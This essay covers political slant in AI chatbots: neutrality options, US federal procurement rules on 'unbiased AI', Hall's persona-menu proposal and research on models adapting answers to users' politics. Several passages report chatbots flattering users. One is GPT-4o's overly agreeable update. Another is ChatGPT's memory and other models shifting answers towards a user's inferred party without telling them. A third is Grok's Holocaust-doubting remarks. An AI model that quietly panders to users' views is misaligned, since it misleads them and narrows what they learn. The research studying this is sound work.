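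The verdicts can also change at different times. Suppose the ministry falls from power, its chatbot survives in an archive, and almost all its users are now historians studying how the regime talked. The chatbot may now embody a different value by Heyndels's standard, and a regulator would have little reason to worry about it, but the officials who commissioned it are still just as much to blame.

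## If full neutrality is out of reach, what can developers and lawmakers do instead?

Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot whether her city should cap rents. No answer is neutral against every baseline, but some responses are still reasonable. The chatbot could give both sides by default and do something else if she asks. It could argue for one side and label whose side it is, or let her choose the point of view. She could also compare answers from models with different slants, if the market offers them.

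| Option | What it protects | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced default | People who never think about a model's politics | Somebody has to decide what balance is, and users may trust the result too much |
| Declared slant | Users' ability to discount what they read | The label may be wrong, and it may not stop the answer from influencing them |
| Chosen slant | Users' freedom to hear the view they want | They may only ever hear their own side |
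| Many differing models | The public, against any one owner's political line | The models may share a slant, or people may stick to the one they agree with |

Relying on many models is attractive because no official has to define neutrality. But according to the early 2025 commentary in City Journal, public debate may narrow if the main models share a slant, and people may retreat into echo chambers if conservatives respond by building slanted models of their own.

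Chatbots also offer less political variety than their marketing suggests. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT and Gemini could be quietly affecting your voting decisions, analysis shows* reports that chatbots marketed as conservative or anti-woke, such as Gab's Arya, often gave left-leaning answers in the Washington Post's test.

### What the US government asks of its suppliers

The federal government's rules for buying AI make balance the default and allow some declared or chosen slant as an exception. They are based on *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an order President Trump signed on 23 July 2025. The order allows agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles.

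The "truth-seeking" principle requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and to acknowledge uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The "ideological neutrality" principle requires them to be nonpartisan tools that don't manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). It also bars developers from intentionally encoding partisan or ideological judgements in a model's output unless they are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user".

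If a supplier breaks these terms and doesn't fix the problem within a reasonable time, the agency can end the contract and charge the supplier for removing the model. The order applies only to what agencies buy. Trump wrote in it that the government should hesitate to regulate AI models in the private market.

In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies how to apply the order. Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, requires them to ask every supplier for four things: its policy on acceptable use, a summary document such as a model card, guidance for users, and a way for users to report answers that break the principles. Agencies may ask for more if the planned use calls for it, including:

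- system prompts, and the kinds of output that filters block
- the results and methods of the supplier's tests for bias
- changes made by a reseller or other middleman
- changes made to comply with the regulations of any government other than the US federal government.

An agency can thus meet the minimum without seeing the documents that would reveal most about a model's political line, such as the system prompt. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies, and the guidance lapses in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

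The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for much of the government, spent most of 2026 turning the principles into a contract clause. Its first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), repeated the neutrality rule and, unlike the budget office's version, mentioned DEI by name. It also allowed the government to test models with its own benchmarks and keep those benchmarks secret.

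After two rounds of public comment, GSA dropped most of this language. The final clause no longer bans partisan judgements, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026). Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to build a model that prioritises accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity. But the government can still test for "unsolicited ideological content", and it can now suspend a model at any time. A June draft had allowed suspension only until the supplier fixed the problem.

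The clause took effect on 19 October 2026. The law firm Wiley notes in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* that formal rulemaking has yet to follow, so the wording could change again. The day after the clause took effect, the Pentagon sent its buyers contract templates based on the original two principles. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that compliance with the White House's directives is mandatory, but each part of the department can adapt the templates. A company that sells the same model to several agencies may therefore have to satisfy differently worded rules.

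### Slant that users request or can see

The exception for judgements that a user prompts is fairly clear. If an official asks for the strongest case against rent control, the model can write it.

The exception for judgements that are "readily accessible" is harder to interpret. Under the order, the budget office must let suppliers be transparent about ideological judgements by disclosing a system prompt, specifications or evaluations. On a generous reading, a company could sell an agency a model that always argues from one doctrine, provided that employees can easily read the instructions that make it do so. But the neutrality principle also requires models to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools", and the exception isn't attached to that requirement, so an agency could cite the requirement to reject the same model.

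The ban on encoded judgements also covers only intentional ones. A left lean absorbed from web text wouldn't break it, unless officials decided that leaving a known lean in place was intentional.

GSA's first draft banned intentional partisan judgements without exception. Read literally, that could have covered a feature that lets employees choose a conservative or progressive point of view. The word "unsolicited" in the final clause seems to restore some of the exception by allowing content that a user asked for. It is less clear whether the clause also allows a slant that the supplier has disclosed but the user didn't request.

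### A government that defines neutrality

The most serious objection to the order is that a government can use a rule about neutrality to impose its own politics. The order itself provides some evidence for this. Its description of DEI includes "incorporation of concepts like" unconscious bias, intersectionality and systemic racism, but it lists no comparable right-wing concepts. A model that explained what sociologists mean by systemic racism and how their critics reply would be treating both sides fairly, but an official could still say that it had incorporated the concept.

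In August 2026, four civil society groups, including EPIC, asked GSA to remove the principles from its clause. They argued that "objectivity" and "historical accuracy" mean little in a contract that doesn't explain how to measure them (EPIC, 2026). If officials also run their own tests, they have wide discretion over who fails. Developers who stand to lose a contract might then alter their models to suit whichever administration is in office.

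Selective enforcement would be another sign that the rule is political. Hickok (2026) reports in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* that a coalition including her own organisation had complained that Grok broke the order, citing its remarks about "white genocide" and its apparent doubts about the Holocaust's death toll. The administration kept expanding its use of Grok. She also notes that the budget office requires changes to existing contracts only "to the extent practicable", and that most leading developers already had contracts.

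One reply to this objection is that any buyer has to say what it wants, and a government that set no standard would be accepting the politics of its suppliers. The American rules are also far narrower than China's, which cover every chatbot offered to the public. A company that dislikes the order can give up federal sales and keep its other customers. GSA also responded to its critics. *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) quotes Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, one of the four groups, who thinks the final clause leaves less room for "political weaponization", though an official could still try to coerce a supplier.

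The objection is a strong criticism of the order's wording, but there is less evidence about the order's effects. Pressure of this kind would be hard to detect, because a company that expects disapproval can adjust its model without anyone ordering it to. City Journal raised this possibility before Trump signed the order. The budget office's list of disclosures wouldn't help, since it covers changes made for foreign governments but not those made to please the US government. Adding the US government to the item on foreign governments would be an easy improvement.

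Lawmakers could avoid much of the problem by requiring disclosure instead of neutrality. Officials would then only have to check whether a company had described its model honestly. City Journal proposed such a law, along with regular audits by independent, nonpartisan organisations. Hickok also wants independent testing, because suppliers now evaluate themselves. Somebody would still have to choose the tests, but if several auditors published their methods, the result would not depend on a single definition of neutrality.

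### Hall's case for an open choice

Andrew Hall, one of the researchers behind the 2025 audit of 24 models, wants users to choose a slant openly. In *Don't Let AI Choose Your Politics For You* (Hall, 2025), he imagines someone asking ChatGPT whether the state should restrict gender-affirming medical care for minors. The chatbot summarises both sides, and the user then asks what she personally should think.

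A chatbot that quietly personalises its answers would search its record of a user's past conversations, find that she cares about trans inclusion, and give her the best argument against restrictions. It might not mention evidence that some treatments may harm children, or the stricter guidelines that several European countries have adopted. The answer would feel right to her, and she wouldn't know that the chatbot had chosen a side for her. Hall would instead have the chatbot offer her a list of perspectives, such as LGBTQ+ rights or conservative social values. He doubts that a chatbot could insist on neutrality, because users dislike refusals.

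His main reason is that a model can't reliably tell what a user wants. People who ask about politics may be undecided, angry or just testing the model, and a model that guesses will tend to drift towards agreeing with them. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o and found within days that it had become excessively agreeable. The company withdrew the update and said it would rely less on guesses about users' intentions.

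Hall built a rough web app to show the alternative. The user types a political question and first gets a neutral answer from Google's Gemini, using instructions Hall adapted from the system prompts of Claude, OpenAI's models and Grok. The user can pick a persona from a menu only after this answer, and the persona then gives a second answer from an openly ideological point of view. Hall wrote the personas with Claude's help, and each is a set of instructions with recommended reading.

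He also sketched three ways to put the idea into an ordinary chatbot:

- The chatbot answers, then invites the user to see a deeper analysis from a named political perspective. This is the least intrusive version, but users may ignore the invitation.
- The chatbot shows answers from different perspectives side by side. Users can't miss the disagreement, but they have more to read, and somebody has to choose the perspectives.
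- The user picks a persona before asking anything. This is the most explicit choice, but it's a nuisance for people who mostly ask about other things, and they may forget what they picked.

Whoever chooses and writes the personas has a good deal of influence. One reader asked why the app offered only five perspectives, including libertarian and MAGA, and suggested adding social democrats, Greens and old-school Republicans. A developer could also write a persona that the people it is meant to represent would consider a caricature. Hall suggests that companies let political groups write or approve their own personas, open a persona marketplace to anyone, or base each persona on the published speeches of a well-known politician.

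Hall reads the White House's guidance as encouraging models to infer what users want, but the exception doesn't require that. His proposal fits the exception better than quiet personalisation does, because a user who picks a slant from a menu has prompted it and can see it. A slant inferred from old conversations is hard to describe as prompted or visible. Hall discloses consulting income from Meta and the investment firm a16z crypto.

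### The same election questions in 160 accounts

*What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, has since measured quiet personalisation in real accounts. Most audits send questions to a model through a programming interface, which bypasses the memory ChatGPT builds from a user's earlier conversations. The Princeton researchers instead recruited 160 ChatGPT users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, all of which had competitive Senate races. The audit ran from 31 October to 3 November 2026, just before the midterm elections.

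Participants told the researchers their party, ideology and voting intentions, but the researchers didn't pass this on to ChatGPT. Each participant then installed a browser extension that sent questions through their own account. The questions covered the Senate candidates' positions, the Trump administration, local election news and advice on how to vote. In one, a Texan who worried most about living costs asked which Senate candidate to support. The extension sent every question four times, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Participants could hide any part of an answer before sharing it.

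Two AI judges, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, rated each answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side), without being told whether ChatGPT had used its memory.

ChatGPT's answers to the same question vary, so some difference in slant would appear even without personalisation. To allow for this, the researchers first measured the difference between two answers with memory off. The difference between an answer that used memory and one that didn't was larger by 0.12 standard deviations, or about 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. An increase this large would be very unlikely to occur by chance (p < 0.001).

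The answers also moved towards the user's party, by an average of 0.10 standard deviations (p < 0.05), or roughly 0.08 points. If the movement was the same for both parties, a Democrat and a Republican who asked the same question would get answers about 0.16 points apart on a scale that is six points from end to end.

The judges found an outright recommendation in only 2 of ChatGPT's 576 answers to requests for voting advice. The sources and tone did not differ substantially. The slant seems to come from what the answers emphasised, which is harder for a user to notice than a recommendation.

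These effects are small, and the researchers describe the results as preliminary. Some of the difference may be useful. If ChatGPT remembers that a user grows soybeans, an answer about tariffs that focuses on farm exports is more relevant to her, though a judge might rate it as slanted. The researchers also note that models can often see a user's name and approximate location even when memory is off, so the comparison may understate the effect of personalisation.

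*AI Pandering*, a preprint from March 2026, supports the same conclusion. Its researchers had AI-simulated users with different political personas talk to ChatGPT and Grok about immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety, without ever stating an ideology. The preprint reports that both chatbots adapted to the politics they could infer. The Princeton audit is better evidence of what people encounter, because its accounts belonged to real users with ordinary histories.

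The White House's order would probably not cover this kind of slant. The exception for slant that users ask for or can readily see doesn't apply here, but OpenAI may have intended only to make answers more relevant, in which case it didn't intentionally encode a partisan judgement.

### How readily models take the user's side

Memory can shift an answer only if the model can respond from more than one political position. Bianchi, Tiscornia and colleagues measured that ability in *Political Plasticity* (May 2026). They expanded an older 20-item questionnaire to 200 yes-or-no questions, half about economic freedom and half about personal freedom. They pushed each model to the left and to the right and counted how many answers changed.

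The researchers first used system prompts that told the model to answer from a left or right position, then prompts that spelled out positions on nine topics, such as gun control and immigration, but most models' answers barely changed. They got larger shifts by including a few sample questions with left-wing or right-wing answers in the user's message. The more samples they included, up to nine, the further the models shifted.

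Much of this proved unreliable. When the researchers reworded the questions so that "yes" became the conservative answer, most models shifted in the wrong direction. This could happen if a model had become more likely to say yes without adopting any ideology. Only the small Gemma 2 model, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano kept moving in the expected direction.

In the final experiment, the researchers mixed both wordings and tested six larger or newer models in six languages. The GPT-5 models moved clearly on both economic and personal freedom in every language. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3 moved less, mostly on personal freedom, and Llama 3.3 hardly moved in English.

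Bianchi and colleagues conclude that newer frontier models adapt reliably while small and older ones don't. That is a broad conclusion to draw from two small models from one company, both from August 2025. The GPT-5 models' shifts were also weaker when the researchers measured the probability of each answer instead of looking only at the most likely one, and the study has the usual weakness of forced-choice tests. But the result is plausible, because a model that is better at following examples should also be better at following political ones.

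This ability has good uses. A persona menu needs a model that can argue convincingly as a libertarian and then as a social democrat. A student preparing for a debate can ask for the other side's best arguments, and a voter can check how her own party would answer an objection. But the same ability also lets a chatbot repeat people's own views back to them when they haven't asked it to.

Letting users openly choose a persona doesn't remove that danger. A conservative who picks the conservative persona every time may read much the same answers as one whose chatbot has inferred his politics without telling him. He has the advantage of knowing that he is hearing one side, but he may know no more about the other. Hall cites research suggesting that people prefer chatbots that share their politics even though those chatbots leave them less informed.

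But companies may overestimate the demand for slanted answers. In Hall's research, Democrats preferred left-leaning answers to right-leaning ones and Republicans the reverse, but both liked neutral answers best. Similarly, in the ratings behind maximum equal approval, people were only slightly less satisfied when an answer included their opponents' case. Hall's prototype therefore uses the right order, giving everybody a balanced answer first and then a slanted one to those who ask. A developer could also stop the chatbot from using its memory of a user's opinions when it answers political questions, while still letting it use her state or job.

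It is unclear whether people learn more from a menu than from quiet personalisation, and Hall lists this among the questions that companies should study. Companies could randomly assign users a balanced chatbot, a menu or a quietly personalised chatbot for a month, then ask them to explain the best arguments of people they disagree with.

### What a one-ideology model should disclose

A party or church that puts its name on a one-ideology model has declared the model's slant. But Arya shows that a name isn't enough. To judge a model, people need to know how it behaves as well as its stated ideology, and how much they need to know depends on their role.

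| Who | What they need to know |
|---|---|
| Users | Which doctrine the model speaks for, who chose it and who can change it; what the model leaves out or refuses to help with; whether it adapts to the user |
| Businesses that build products on the model | The same, plus the system prompt, the filters and any changes made for a government |
| Independent testers | The developer's own test methods and results, with access to the finished product |

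Users need the main facts on the first screen, in a sentence or two. "This assistant answers as a democratic socialist and won't write campaign material for other parties" is more useful to them than a 40-page model card. They also need to know about changes. GSA's clause gives contractors seven days to tell the government about a change that materially increases bias, but a public model could show a similar notice to all its users.

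A business that builds on a model can keep the developer's disclosure from reaching users. If a homework app runs on a one-ideology model and doesn't mention it, the pupil never sees the developer's honest label. The duty to disclose should therefore pass to whoever offers the model to the public. The White House's guidance has a version of this, an optional request for details of a middleman's changes, but the answers go to an agency. Hickok likewise criticizes the guidance as a whole because the public can't see what suppliers disclose.

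Testers are needed because a political line in a model's weights can't be read as text. Publishing the weights wouldn't help most users, and the order directs the budget office to avoid requiring it where practicable. A tester can instead compare the model's answers with its declared doctrine and check whether it describes rival doctrines in terms their supporters would accept. The fine-tuning experiments are a reason to test beyond politics too, for example whether the slant has affected medical advice. Testers should also use established accounts, because a new one may not show how the model uses its memory.

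Developers can be honest about a one-ideology model by fully disclosing its slant, but even an accurate label is little help to people whose government has blocked every other model.
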